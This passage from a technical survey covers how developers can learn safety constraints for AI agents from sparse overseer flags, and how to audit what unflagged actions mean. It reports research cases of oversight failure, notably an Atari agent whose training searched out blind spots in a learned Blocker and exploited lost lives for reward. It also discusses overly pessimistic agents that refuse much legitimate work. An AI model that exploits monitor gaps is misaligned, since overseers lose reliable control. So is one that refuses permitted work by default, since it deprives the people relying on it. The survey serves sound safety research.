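The label in the first part is sometimes wrong, because the unlabeled data contain costly trajectories too. The unsafe examples were chosen at random from the top 30% by cost. If that means the costliest three in ten trajectories, the unlabeled trajectory in a pair would be among them 30% of the time and would cost more than the unsafe example in half of those cases, so about 15% of the labels would be wrong. Burnwal and colleagues found that the wrong labels did little harm, presumably because most labels are still correct.

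On all six tasks, OSIL's policies were about as safe as a policy trained with true rewards and costs. On average, OSIL did nearly 2.8 times as well on safety as the best competing method, without losing much reward. Replacing the learned costs with the true ones made almost no difference on the speed tasks but improved results on the circling task.

Burnwal and colleagues also trained OSIL on the circling task with 50, 20, 10 and 5 unsafe trajectories. Safety gradually declined as the number fell, but OSIL stayed ahead of the other methods throughout. They attribute the decline to smaller sets covering fewer kinds of unsafe behavior. If so, five examples of different mistakes might be more useful than 50 of the same one.

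### Starting from safe demonstrations

A developer may have safe demonstrations instead of unsafe examples. Peng and Billard train a policy to maximize reward, which tends to produce some trajectories that break the unknown constraint. The policy's trajectories are unlabeled, because a new way of doing a task may be safe. The method treats the parts that are far from any demonstration as reliably unsafe and trains a classifier to separate them from the demonstrations. This is a two-step positive-unlabeled (PU) method in which the labeled examples are safe rather than unsafe.

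An agent that learns from this kind of data can easily become too cautious. In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) look for constraints that forbid behavior the expert avoided even though it would have earned more reward. They point out that a constraint against everything the expert didn't do fits the demonstrations perfectly. They therefore use demonstrations of several tasks that share a safety constraint. For example, an engineer fixing spelling mistakes has no reason to edit a program's release settings, so an agent that saw only this task might conclude that editing them is forbidden. If it also saw the engineer edit them to publish a new version, it would learn that such edits can be safe.

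More demonstrations of the same task would help much less. The agent needs to see situations in which the expert had a reason to take an action, because only then is avoiding it evidence that the action is unsafe.

### Unsafe behavior that never draws a flag

Suppose the overseer in the 10,000-action example flags some of the file deletions but never flags password-writing, which makes up 5% of the agent's actions. If we treat each action as a separate decision, SafeDICE and RIFT (with a very small ω) would both remove the deletions and leave the other actions in the same proportions to one another. Password-writing would then rise from 5% of actions to 5/95, or about 5.3%.

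RLIF would give the agent no reason to avoid writing passwords. If writing them kept the agent from stalling, it would also prevent the interventions that stalling tends to cause, and RLIF would reward the agent for it.

SafeMIL and OSIL could fail in a similar way. If password-writing occurs in the unlabeled trajectories but not in those marked unsafe, the training label lowers its estimated cost. The cost model then treats it as a sign of safety, and the agent imitates the trajectories that contain it. Burnwal and colleagues acknowledge that the agent may not learn to avoid an important kind of unsafe behavior if the labeled examples leave it out.

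Learning from demonstrations would probably lead to the opposite result. If the experts never wrote passwords to logs, the agent could learn to avoid doing so without any flags, though it might also avoid many harmless actions that the experts had no reason to take. But this could fail if log entries containing passwords look very similar to the ordinary entries in the demonstrations. If the experts sometimes wrote passwords to logs, the agent would learn that doing so is safe.

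No experiment with RLIF, RIFT, SafeDICE, SafeMIL or OSIL was designed to leave one kind of harm completely unflagged and then measure how often the trained agent caused it. Jang and colleagues came fairly close with a small grid in which two unsafe routes appeared in different proportions in the labeled and unlabeled data. SafeDICE avoided both routes, but both had some labels, and they reported the result as a map of the policy's moves, without violation rates. Burnwal and colleagues tried unsafe sets that also contained low-reward trajectories, so costly behavior was underrepresented. No method they tested, including OSIL, learned a safe policy from these sets.

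The closest test was more or less accidental. In some of the spacecraft experiments, the overseer reacted only to the craft's horizontal motion, so it never intervened to stop the craft from crashing straight into the ground. RIFT usually landed safely, but its failures were crashes. The agent's only protection against them was what it had learned from its starting policy.

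## States the overseers never reviewed

The spacecraft's overseer watched every descent and still ignored one kind of crash. Harm can also go unflagged because it happens in a state that nobody has reviewed. The agent may never have been there before, or it may have been there many times unobserved. Either way, the overseer had no chance to flag the harm, and the usual classifier tests don't reveal a problem.

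### How an unfamiliar hazard gets a low score

Suppose the agent in the 10,000-action example gets a new tool for sharing folders online and uses it 100 times to make a private folder public, which is unsafe every time. A classifier trained on the old log has learned two warning signs, deleting files outside the agent's folder and writing passwords to logs. Sharing a folder involves neither, so the classifier is likely to give it a risk of zero, like the 9,000 other actions that were never flagged. Correcting for the overseer's flag propensity doesn't help, because zero divided by 0.05 is still zero.

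The old log contains no case of folder sharing, so the true risk could be anything from 0% to 100%. An ordinary classifier still gives every action a single score, and for an unfamiliar action that score depends on whichever features happened to matter during training. Testing the classifier on a held-out fifth of the old log would not reveal this problem, because that fifth contains no folder sharing either.

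If nobody reviews the 100 actions and the developer retrains with silence counted as safety, they will seem to confirm the low score.

### Distance from past flags

Two-step methods can make this worse by the way they choose "reliable negatives". One version that Bekker and Davis describe takes the unlabeled cases farthest from their nearest labeled positives. Another clusters all the cases and takes every cluster with no labeled positive. A new kind of hazard could easily form such a cluster.

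A version based on a statistical model of the labeled positives selects the cases least likely under the model as reliable negatives, up to the number of labeled positives. With 300 flags, it would select 300 reliable negatives. If folder sharing is less like the flagged actions than anything else in the log, all 100 cases of it will be among them, whereas a random sample of 300 unflagged actions would contain about three. A hazard that accounts for 1% of the log would then make up a third of the method's examples of safe behavior.

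Distance from the labeled cases is a more sensible guide when those cases are the normal ones. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo-Labeling for Robust Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Gabetni, Rocchi and colleagues, 2026) uses PU learning to detect images that differ from a familiar collection, such as blurred or computer-generated ones. Its labeled positives are familiar images, and the method starts by treating the unlabeled images farthest from them as the shifted ones. Peng and Billard's robot likewise treated behavior far from its safe demonstrations as unsafe. But if a developer gave the image-detection algorithm flagged actions as its positives, it would start by treating unfamiliar actions as safe.

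### The Atari experiment

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) shows how an agent can find a gap of this kind by itself. The experiment tested whether an agent could learn a video game without causing a single catastrophe. The researchers defined a catastrophe for each of three Atari games: moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the player's own barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner. A player could avoid each of these at the last moment, so the overseer had to recognize danger but didn't have to play well.

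The procedure had three stages:

1. For about 4.5 hours, a person watched every frame of a slowed-down game. When the agent was about to cause a catastrophe, the person blocked the action and substituted a safe one, and the agent received a penalty.
2. The researchers trained a neural network, the Blocker, to predict which actions the person would block.
3. The Blocker replaced the person, and the agent trained at normal speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

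The researchers trained the Blocker to treat every action the overseer let pass as safe. This closed-world assumption was fairly reasonable here, because two of the researchers did the overseeing and looked at every frame. The researchers also made the Blocker cautious. Its threshold for blocking could start very low, which caused many false alarms, and then rise until the agent could learn the game.

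In Pong and Space Invaders, the agent caused no catastrophes and still played well. Without oversight, agents caused more than ten thousand in each game. The Pong Blocker also stopped every catastrophe when the researchers used it on other agents, including one they had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. The hazard in Pong is very simple, and the Blocker needed only 120 examples to learn it.

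Road Runner was harder because losing a life at the right moment let the agent replay part of the first level, where it could earn more points than on the second. An early version of the Blocker kept deaths rare until, after 16 million frames, the agent discovered that it could run along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote, the character that chases it. The death rate then rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight.

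The danger was familiar, since touching the Coyote was the main way to die everywhere on the level, but the position was new. Saunders and colleagues suspect that the Blocker failed because this part of the screen looked different from its training images. The low death rate up to then was weak evidence that the Blocker would work there. And because the agent gained from any death the Blocker failed to prevent, its training amounted to a search for the Blocker's mistakes. A similar selection effect occurs when an agent picks the most rewarding permitted action.

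The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistaken labels in the 20,000 frames they had used to train the Blocker, and trained it again. Deaths fell from one in 500 frames to one in 10,000, compared with one in 200 without oversight. Twenty minutes is too short to study 20,000 frames one by one. According to the paper's appendix, the researchers reviewed whole episodes and looked for frames where the Blocker disagreed with the label.

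This was a large gain for very little work, and it suggests that even an attentive overseer leaves errors worth correcting. But the paper doesn't report how many labels were wrong, how many of those were missed catastrophes and how many were harmless actions blocked by mistake, or whether any came from the top of the screen. The new labels may have closed the gap there or simply made the Blocker better overall.

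### Fewer flags as the agent improves

At the start of the Pong experiment, one observation in 166 was a catastrophe that the person had to block. After 200,000 frames the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, and the figure was about one in 100,000. Saunders and colleagues calculate what this does to the cost of oversight:

time needed = time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed.

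At 0.8 seconds per observation, collecting 120 catastrophes took about four hours. Collecting them would have taken 110 days if the agent had already known how to avoid the zone. By one estimate, a person would need at least a year to see all the places where the agent can fall off a ledge in Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms to explore.

Fewer flags can also mislead a developer about how safe the agent has become. Suppose the agent in the 10,000-action example stops deleting files outside its folder and otherwise behaves as before. It will write passwords in about 526 of its next 10,000 actions, and the overseer will flag about 26 of those. Flags have fallen by 91%, but unsafe actions have fallen by only 47%. The unsafe rate α has dropped from 10% to 5.3%, and the flag rate c has dropped from 0.30 to 0.05 because the remaining unsafe actions are all hard to notice. A developer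 who still used the old flag rate would estimate 88 unsafe actions, about a sixth of the true number.

The agent also spends its time differently once it stops taking some of its old actions, and it may start using tools or folders the overseer has never examined. Even a careful estimate of α from the old log then applies to work the agent no longer does.

If the developer retrains only on recent data, the flagged file deletions drop out and the classifier may stop treating deletion as dangerous. Something similar happened to a Pong agent that received penalties for catastrophes but had no Blocker. It never stopped causing them, because it forgot how bad they were and had to cause another to relearn. In a trained agent of the same type, the probability of choosing a catastrophic action in the relevant situation drifted between one in a billion and 30%. Keeping the old flags avoids this problem,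 but the training data then mixes flags from one period with unflagged actions from another, which most PU methods don't allow for.

### Blind spots

Sometimes an agent can't tell that it is in an unfamiliar state, because its features don't capture what is new. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a self-driving car trained in a simulator without ambulances. On a real road, the car perceives an ambulance as ordinary traffic and keeps driving when it should pull over.

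A state, as the agent perceives it, can correspond to several real situations. It is a blind spot if the agent's chosen action would be unacceptable in at least one of them. One report of an unacceptable action therefore proves that a state is a blind spot, but no number of acceptable actions proves that it isn't, because the same action may be unacceptable in another situation that looks the same to the agent, such as one with an ambulance.

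The method first combines the overseer's labels for each state, allowing for the chance that a state is a blind spot even though the agent has so far acted acceptably there. It then trains a classifier to predict blind spots in states the agent hasn't visited. This works only if blind spots correlate with something the agent can perceive. For example, a self-driving car with no concept of an ambulance might still detect that the ambulance is unusually large.

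The researchers tested the method with simulated overseers in two games. In one, the agent catches falling fruit but can't see that some of it is bad. A strict overseer accepted only the best action, while a lenient one objected only to serious mistakes. The table gives F1 scores for predicting blind spots in states the feedback had not covered.

| How the overseer gave feedback | Strict overseer | Lenient overseer |
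|---|---|---|
| Judged the agent's action in randomly chosen states | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Watched the agent play and corrected it | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Played the game, then judged where the agent would have acted differently | 0.45 | 0.15 |

Random states gave by far the best coverage, though Ramakrishnan and colleagues note that no person would normally give feedback this way. Overseers who play the game themselves give poor coverage because good players avoid danger and so never see the states in which the agent would go wrong.

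In the second game, which involves flying between pipes, the agent could ask for help whenever it predicted a blind spot. With a lenient overseer, an agent that never asked scored −316 and one that always asked scored 13. After learning from corrections, the agent scored −125 and asked 14% of the time. After learning from play followed by judgments, it scored −373, so this feedback seems to have made it do worse than never asking. The overseer had shown the agent how to fly low and had judged the agent's own actions in the opening states acceptable. The agent therefore didn't ask for help there, flew high and hit the hazard.

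Later work on blind spots has had mixed results. In *A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors* (2021), a statistical model correctly inferred from demonstrations that a simulated agent was color-blind. But when 30% of the agent's actions were random, a version that didn't allow for noise wrongly inferred further blind spots from them. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022) planted known blind spots in image classifiers and tested four methods for finding them. The best method found 48% and the worst found 9%, so failing to find a blind spot with such a method is weak evidence that none exists.

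### Guarantees when the data change

Several theorems cover PU learning when the labeled and unlabeled examples come from different distributions. *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* (Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis, 2025) considers a learner whose positive examples come from the distribution it will face in future, but whose unlabeled examples come from a different one. For an agent, the positives would be flagged actions from its current work, and the unlabeled examples would be unflagged actions from an old log. The flags must satisfy SCAR.

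The old log must also satisfy a smoothness condition. For every set of actions,

share of current work ≤ (1/σ) · (share of old log)^(1/q),

where σ is between 0 and 1 and q is at least 1. With σ = 0.5 and q = 1, a kind of action that made up 1% of the old log can make up at most 2% of current work. If a kind of action had no chance of appearing in the old log, the condition says that it can't occur now. The theorem therefore covers an agent that does familiar things in new proportions. It doesn't cover the agent with a new folder-sharing tool.

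Under these conditions, any list of hypotheses with a finite VC dimension is learnable. The number of examples needed to get the error below ε grows roughly in proportion to 1/(εσ)^(2q). For an error of 5% with σ = 0.5, this factor is 1,600 when q = 1 but about 2.6 million when q = 2, so the guarantee quickly comes to require far more examples as the old log becomes less similar to the current work.

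Lee and colleagues also show that familiar training methods can fail here even with unlimited data. One is the rule of choosing the largest permitted set, which may pick a hypothesis that permits many old actions the agent no longer takes but raises false alarms in its current work. They solve this by applying the rule about 1/ε times. Each round uses only the unlabeled cases in the region where the previous answer might be wrong, and the final classifier marks a case as positive only if every round did. They call the rule "pessimistic", which is confusing when positive means unsafe, because the rule then permits as much as it can.

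Even with enough examples, finding the best hypothesis can take impossibly long. In *Gaussian Partitioning for Reliable Learning of Multi-Index Models*, Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues (2026) give a much faster algorithm for rules that mark an action as positive when several weighted sums of its features all pass a threshold. Its running time is the number of features raised to an exponent that grows with the logarithm of 1/ε, where ε is the target error. Previously, that exponent grew with a power of 1/ε. They also prove that a broad class of algorithms can't do substantially better. Their result requires the unlabeled features to follow bell curves, which is unlikely in an agent's log.

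After an agent has learned to avoid a hazard, the mismatch is usually reversed, and the flags are old while the unlabeled log is new. Mansouri and Ben-David find this case much harder. They prove that the number of examples needed can grow exponentially with the number of features, even for a very simple list of hypotheses and even if the flags cover every part of the unsafe actions at at least half its proper rate.

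Their algorithm divides the space of features into small boxes, discards every labeled positive in a box that contains no unlabeled case, and then applies the largest-set rule. It needs a minimum margin between safe and unsafe actions, and enough unlabeled cases to fill the boxes that matter. With ten features scaled from 0 to 1 and a margin of 0.1, there are 10¹⁵ boxes.

Discarding old positives could also be dangerous for an agent. Once the agent has stopped deleting files outside its folder, its new log contains no such deletions, so the algorithm would discard all 275 flags on them. The resulting classifier might permit these deletions without breaking the guarantee, which concerns only average error on data like the new log. If the agent stopped making these deletions only because a classifier did not permit them, it still needs those flags to keep avoiding them.

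In *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with Arbitrary Positive Shift*, Hammoudeh and Lowd allow the labeled positives to be arbitrarily unrepresentative. They need unlabeled data from both the old and the new setting, and the negatives must have the same distribution in both. For an agent, the negatives are safe actions, so these would have to look the same as before, and anything new in the log would have to be unsafe. The method would correctly treat the 100 public folders as unsafe, but a new tool normally also brings new safe actions, and the method would have no basis for permitting them.

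*Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) doesn't require anyone to know what kind of shift has occurred, but it needs a small amount of data from the new setting, and the developer has to specify the class priors. When an agent has just started a new kind of work, nobody knows the new unsafe rate needed to set those priors.

### Detecting unfamiliar states

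A classifier's scores mean little in unfamiliar states, so an agent could try to recognize such states and stop. Saunders and colleagues suggest that the overseer take a break while the agent is in familiar states and return when the agent is about to enter, say, a new room. They add that the detector must never miss a new catastrophe, which is a demanding condition. A detector might well have identified the Road Runner agent's position at the top of the screen as unfamiliar. But a detector that used the same features as the car would miss the ambulance, because the road looks normal in those features.

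Theory suggests that reliable detection is hard in general. Diakonikolas and colleagues study learners that may abstain on unfamiliar cases and learners that may reject a whole new data set. Both kinds of learner have labeled examples of each class, which is more than an agent gets from flags. Yet at least for the same broad class of algorithms, even rules with just two thresholds require resources that scale as the number of features raised to a power that grows with 1/ε², where ε is the permitted error. Halving ε therefore roughly quadruples the exponent.

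Practical detectors also have trouble with gradual changes. Gabetni and colleagues report that standard methods for spotting unfamiliar images are ineffective when the subject stays the same and only the style or quality changes. If familiar and shifted cases are equally common, the lowest error rate that any detector can achieve is

½ · (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. With a TV of 0.2, even a perfect detector would be wrong 40% of the time. Their own method nearly matches detectors trained with full labels, and it carries over to other types of shift. But it learns from a pool of images that already includes shifted ones, so an agent would have to act in some unfamiliar states before the detector could be trained.

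A detector also interrupts ordinary work. If it catches 95% of the 100 folder-sharing actions and wrongly stops 5% of the 10,000 familiar ones, it stops 595 actions, 500 of them wrongly, and five private folders still become public.

### Pessimism and its price

A pessimistic agent assumes an action is unsafe until it has evidence otherwise. In practice, this often means staying close to recorded behavior. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) describes one such agent, which generates several candidate actions and judges them with a learned hazard estimate. On a simulated walking task, increasing the number of candidates from one to 64 lowered the safety cost from 0.50 to 0.31 and the reward from 0.75 to 0.69. On a hopping task, increasing it from one to 16 lowered the cost from 0.40 to zero and raised the reward from 0.50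 to 0.83.

More candidates made this agent safer, although the selection effect would normally make it more dangerous. This is probably because the candidates all resembled recorded behavior, where the hazard estimate was fairly accurate. The researchers also measured the estimate's errors on the actions the trained agent took, which is a better test than accuracy on the old records.

A hazard check becomes less effective when the tasks change. In *WAtcher* (2026), a learned check screens a robot's planned movements and replaces those it classifies as hazardous with a retreat. On four tasks from its training, in new scenes, the check cut the share of trials with a hazard from 21.3% to 6.3%, a 70% reduction, and the robot completed slightly more tasks than without it. On four unfamiliar tasks, the share fell from 29.8% to 17.3%, a 42% reduction. The 70% figure comes from only 80 trials.

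The researchers also rejected the same number of movements at random, which lowered the hazard rate on the training tasks from 21.3% to 18.8%. A small part of the check's benefit therefore came from the robot doing less. Any evaluation of a pessimistic agent needs this kind of comparison.

*EnvTrap* (2026) tested a guard for robots on hazards that were absent from its training, such as an object balanced in the gap of a drawer the robot is about to open. The guard still helped with every model tested, but it apparently reduced the number of tasks completed. The new hazards depended on where objects were placed, so a guard that handles them may still fail on other types of danger.

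Pessimism can also prevent an agent from ever getting the evidence it needs. Suppose the agent refuses each kind of action until the rule of three puts that kind's unsafe rate below 5%. If the overseer flags 30% of unsafe actions, this takes 200 unflagged cases. If 7,500 of the 9,000 safe actions in the example belong to kinds common enough to have that many cases, the agent gives up the other 1,500, a sixth of its useful work. It can't collect the missing cases itself because it refuses to take those actions. Someone else has to provide them, for example by demonstrating the actions or reviewing them before the agent acts.

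An agent that stays close to the actions in its log can still repeat any harm already recorded there. A novelty detector would classify password-writing as entirely familiar, and would do the same for the public folders after the first hundred. The agent should instead compare each new action with those an overseer has examined, which requires logging inspections as well as flags.

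## Testing what silence means

An inspection log shows which actions an overseer looked at, but not how many dangers the overseer missed. To find that out, a developer needs further evidence, such as a second review of unflagged actions or planted cases with known answers. Scores that need only the existing flags take less time and money, but they can be badly misleading.

### Scores computed from flags

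A classifier's recall is the share of unsafe actions that it catches. The developer doesn't know which silent actions are unsafe, but can measure the share of flagged actions that the classifier catches. Bekker and Davis note that the two shares are equal under SCAR. Otherwise, the share of flagged actions caught weights each unsafe action by its propensity. In the 10,000-action example, a file deletion counts eleven times as much as a case of password-writing, so a classifier that refuses only file deletions catches 92% of the flagged actions but only half of the unsafe ones.

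A common score for choosing between PU classifiers has the same flaw. The score is recall squared, divided by the share of actions the classifier refuses. When computed with the true recall, it equals precision times recall, divided by α, where precision is the share of refused actions that are unsafe. A high score then requires both good precision and good recall.

| The classifier refuses | Recall on flags | True recall | Score from flags | Score from true recall |
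|---|---|---|---|---|
| File deletion only | 92% | 50% | 16.8 | 5 |
| Both unsafe kinds | 100% | 100% | 10 | 10 |

The score from flags favors the classifier that misses every password.

*Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Jain, White and Radivojac, 2017) also shows how to calculate precision. The developer multiplies α by the recall on flags and divides by the share of actions refused. With the true α, the deletion-only classifier gets a precision of 183%, which is impossible and so at least warns the developer that something is wrong. With 5.5%, the α that most estimators would give for this log, precision is exactly 100%. The classifier would then appear to have 92% recall and no false alarms, and the developer would see no sign of a problem in these figures.

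Wang and colleagues recommend another measure that doesn't require α. It is the probability that a random flagged action scores higher than a random unflagged one, with ties counting as half. When the flag propensity is constant, a classifier that does better on this measure also ranks unsafe actions above safe ones more reliably. In the example, the right classifier does better, with 0.964 to 0.947. But if the overseer flagged only 1% of password-writing instead of 5%, the deletion-only classifier would do better, with 0.980 to 0.963.

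Zavitsanos and Paliouras point out that changing the loss function doesn't remove the bias under SAR either, because the bias comes from which positives have labels.

Social media companies have faced a similar problem. By 2021, over 97% of the hate speech Facebook removed had been found by its software before any user reported it. Facebook (2021) said this rate didn't measure what the company was missing, and that it relied more on prevalence, the share of content people see that breaks the rules. Facebook (2019) said it estimates prevalence by sampling the content people saw and labeling how much of it broke the rules.

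### Auditing silent actions

A developer can do the same with silent actions by having someone thoroughly investigate a random sample. In the example, 700 of the 9,700 silent actions are unsafe, so 200 audits should find about 14. If they find 14, the estimated unsafe share is 7.0%, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.2% to 11.4%. That implies between about 410 and 1,110 hidden unsafe actions, with a best estimate of 679. Adding the 300 flagged ones puts α between 7.1% and 14.1% and the flag rate c between 21% and 42%. Even with only 200 audits, the range for α excludes the 5.5% that estimators get from the flags alone.

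The audit also corrects the recall estimate. Suppose 4 of the 14 unsafe actions delete files and 10 write passwords. Each audited action represents 48.5 silent ones, so the deletion-only classifier catches an estimated 275 + 4 × 48.5 = 469 of 979 unsafe actions, or 48%, which is close to the true 50%.

Random audits are inefficient when unsafe actions are rare. If one silent action in 1,000 were unsafe, 200 audits would find none 82% of the time. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest deals with this. Its system is more likely to sample items that many people saw or that a model rates as risky. It weights each sampled item by the inverse of its chance of selection to cancel the effect of the uneven sampling. The risk scores affect which items the system samples, but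 not how it labels them.

In the example, suppose each draw is ten times as likely to pick a given silent action of either flagged kind as any other silent action. About 88 of 200 audits would then find an unsafe action, and the margin of error in estimating the number of hidden unsafe actions, which is 700, would shrink from about 350 to about 110.

Weighting the audit by risk score works less well for unfamiliar hazards with low scores, such as the 100 private folders that the agent made public. If the log also contained those cases, an evenly random audit of 200 actions would miss all of them 13% of the time, compared with 29% for the weighted audit. A developer who uses risk scores should therefore choose part of the audit evenly at random.

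Auditors also make mistakes. Let u be the true unsafe share of the actions under audit, h the share of unsafe actions that the auditor recognizes, and f the share of safe actions that the auditor wrongly calls unsafe. Then

measured share = h · u + f · (1 − u).

If the true share u is 0.1%, the detection rate h is 90% and the false-alarm rate f is 0.1%, the measured share is 0.19%, almost twice the true one. For rare violations, Dobi and colleagues therefore worry more about false alarms than about misses. A developer who knows h and f can calculate the true share by subtracting f from the measured share and dividing the result by h − f. Dobi and colleagues estimate h and f on a random part of the same sample, because auditors may make more mistakes on risky items than on a convenient set of test cases.

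In the 10,000-action example, the auditors' misses matter more. Auditors who were no better than the original overseer would find about 3 unsafe actions in 200 instead of 14, and the developer would infer about 150 hidden ones instead of 700. Auditors need more time or information than the overseer had, which makes each audit expensive. Pinterest had a language model label the sample, after checking its decisions against human reviewers' labels, and reports that this costs less than a tenth as much as human review. The resulting estimates correlate only weakly with confirmed user reports, which suggests that a developer shouldn't expect the number of flags to track the number of unsafe actions.

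### Planting known unsafe actions

Airports test their security staff by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and counting how many the staff catch. A developer can likewise insert known unsafe actions into the stream that overseers review. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers was a test of this kind, and its sample was large enough to estimate the overall refusal rate to within about two percentage points.

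Suppose the developer plants 100 file deletions and 100 cases of password-writing, and the overseer flags about 55 of the deletions and 5 of the password cases. Dividing the real flags by these rates gives 275/0.55 = 500 and 25/0.05 = 500, the correct numbers of unsafe actions. The password estimate is imprecise, though, because 5 flags out of 100 give a 95% interval for the propensity of 2.2% to 11.2%. The number of unsafe password-writing actions could therefore be anywhere from 224 to all 500. Even 224 is about five times the 45 that the developer would infer by assuming SCAR.

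The developer has to calculate a separate flagging rate for each kind of danger. If 180 of the 200 planted actions deleted files and 20 wrote passwords, the overseer would flag half overall. Applying that average to the 300 real flags would give an estimate of 600 unsafe actions instead of 1,000.

Planted cases need to be realistic, because overseers who can recognize a test will probably look harder at it, making the measured propensity too high. Planting many cases may also keep overseers more alert than usual, because they find danger more often. In a log with only ten real unsafe actions, 200 planted ones would make up 95% of the dangers the overseers saw. The software must stop every planted action that the overseer misses, and the developer must remove the planted cases from the log before estimating α.

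### Comparing two reviewers

Capture-recapture needs neither planted cases nor a perfect auditor. Ecologists use it to count fish. They catch some, mark and release them, and later check what share of a second catch carries a mark. A developer can have two reviewers examine the same actions without seeing each other's flags. If the first flags n₁ actions, the second flags n₂, and both flag m of the same ones, then

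estimated number of unsafe actions = n₁ · n₂ / m.

The second reviewer's flags can be used to estimate what share of the unsafe actions the first reviewer caught. If the first reviewer caught half of the actions that the second flagged, the first probably caught about half of all the unsafe actions.

The table applies the formula to two independent reviewers with the propensities from the example. The flag counts are averages, so they include fractions.

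| Actions | First reviewer | Second reviewer | Both | Estimate | True number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File deletion | 275 | 275 | 151.25 | 500 | 500 |
| Password-writing | 25 | 25 | 1.25 | 500 | 500 |
| Both kinds pooled | 300 | 300 | 152.5 | 590 | 1,000 |

The pooled estimate is too low because both reviewers find the same dangers easy to spot. The first reviewer caught 51% of the actions the second reviewer flagged but only 30% of all unsafe actions. Estimating each kind of unsafe action separately removes this bias, but the reviewers are then expected to share just over one password-writing flag. There is a 29% chance that they share none, in which case the formula would divide by zero.

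Reviewers with opposite strengths cause the reverse error. If the second reviewer caught 5% of deletions and 55% of password-writing, the pooled overlap would average 27.5 actions and the estimate would be about 3,270. Separating the kinds would again correct the error. Differences in difficulty that the log doesn't record are harder to handle, because the developer can't use them to separate the actions.

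A full second review takes far more work than 200 audits, but it also finds about 148 unsafe actions that the first reviewer missed. The developer could instead have both reviewers examine only a random part of the log.

### Testing whether SCAR holds

Before choosing a training method, a developer may want to know whether the flags satisfy SCAR. Teisseyre, Furmańczyk and Mielniczuk (2024), in *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, propose a statistical test. Under SCAR, flagged actions have the same distribution of features as unsafe actions in general, so a clear difference between the two is evidence against SCAR. The test has five steps:

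1. Train a classifier to separate flagged from silent actions.
2. Use α to calculate how many unsafe actions are hidden, and assume that they are the silent actions with the highest scores.
3. Measure how much the flagged actions differ from the whole supposed unsafe group.
4. Assign flags at random within that group several hundred times, and measure the difference each time.
5. Reject SCAR if fewer than 5% of the random differences are at least as large as the real one.

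With an α of 10%, the test works well in the 10,000-action example. The 700 highest-scoring unflagged actions are exactly the hidden unsafe ones. File deletions make up half of all unsafe actions but 92% of the flags, a share that random flagging would almost never produce.

With an α of 5.5%, the developer would look for only 245 hidden unsafe actions and pick the 225 silent deletions and 20 cases of password-writing. Deletions would make up 92% of this supposed unsafe group, the same as their share of the flags, so the test would fail, finding no difference. The 5.5% comes from estimators that assume SCAR, so using it to test SCAR is circular. An audit can estimate α without assuming SCAR.

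Teisseyre and colleagues found that too high a value of α does more harm than too low a value, because safe actions enter the supposed unsafe group and the test often rejects SCAR when it is true. However, wrongly accepting SCAR is usually worse for an agent's safety. Teisseyre and colleagues also consider it the more serious error, since methods for SAR still work when SCAR holds, though more slowly.

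On seven real data sets, the recommended version of the test kept its false rejection rate to the intended 5%. Its detection rate for mild violations of SCAR ranged from about 5%, which is no better than chance, to 100%, depending on the data and on how the labels depended on the features. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence for SCAR unless the developer knows that the test would detect a violation of the expected kind.

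The test also can't detect dependence on something the log doesn't record. If flags depend on which reviewer was on duty, and the shifts are unrelated to the recorded features, the log will look as if SCAR held.

### Labels for safe actions

Overseers could record "reviewed and safe" as well as flags. Wang and colleagues note that even some confirmed negatives let a developer use ordinary supervised learning, which can greatly improve performance. The developer can also measure false alarms directly instead of deriving them from α.

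But a careless "safe" label can be worse than silence. Suppose the overseer in the example inspects a random 60% of actions and marks each one as either unsafe or safe. Given the propensities of 0.55 and 0.05, the overseer recognizes 275 of 300 inspected deletions as unsafe, but only 25 of 300 inspected cases of password-writing. The overseer labels the other 300 inspected unsafe actions "safe", along with 5,400 actions that are safe. Only about 5% of the "safe" labels are wrong, but most of the errors concern passwords. A classifier would learn from 275 examples of password-writing labeled "safe" and only 25 labeled "unsafe".

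It helps to record what the overseer checked. A reviewer can confirm "no change outside the agent's folder" without implying that the log is free of passwords. A developer could reserve the general label "safe" for thorough audits. The 200 audits in the example would provide 186 such labels. Because the auditors chose those actions at random, the labels would also cover ordinary work, whereas overseers left to choose might confirm only obviously harmless actions.

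### Asking about selected actions

In active learning, an agent asks the overseer about the actions that would teach it most instead of waiting for flags. Mansouri and colleagues analyze a version in which the overseer, as with flags, answers only if the action is unsafe, and then only with probability ω. Otherwise the agent learns nothing from the query. If ω is the same for every unsafe action, this is equivalent to SCAR.

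When α is known, the agent starts with the hypotheses that mark at most about that share of actions as unsafe. It then repeats three steps:

1. Draw an action at random, and ask about it only if the remaining hypotheses disagree.
2. If the overseer flags it, discard every hypothesis that marks it as safe. If not, keep them all.
3. Stop when the remaining hypotheses disagree about no more than a share ε of actions.

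Mansouri and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the final error is at most ε and the number of queries is at most a constant times

ln(1/ε) · θ² · [d · ln θ + ln ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ)] / ω.

Here d is the VC dimension of the list of hypotheses. The disagreement coefficient, θ, measures how much disagreement is possible among similar hypotheses. If each hypothesis in a group differs from a central one on at most 1% of actions, the group as a whole disagrees about at most θ% of actions.

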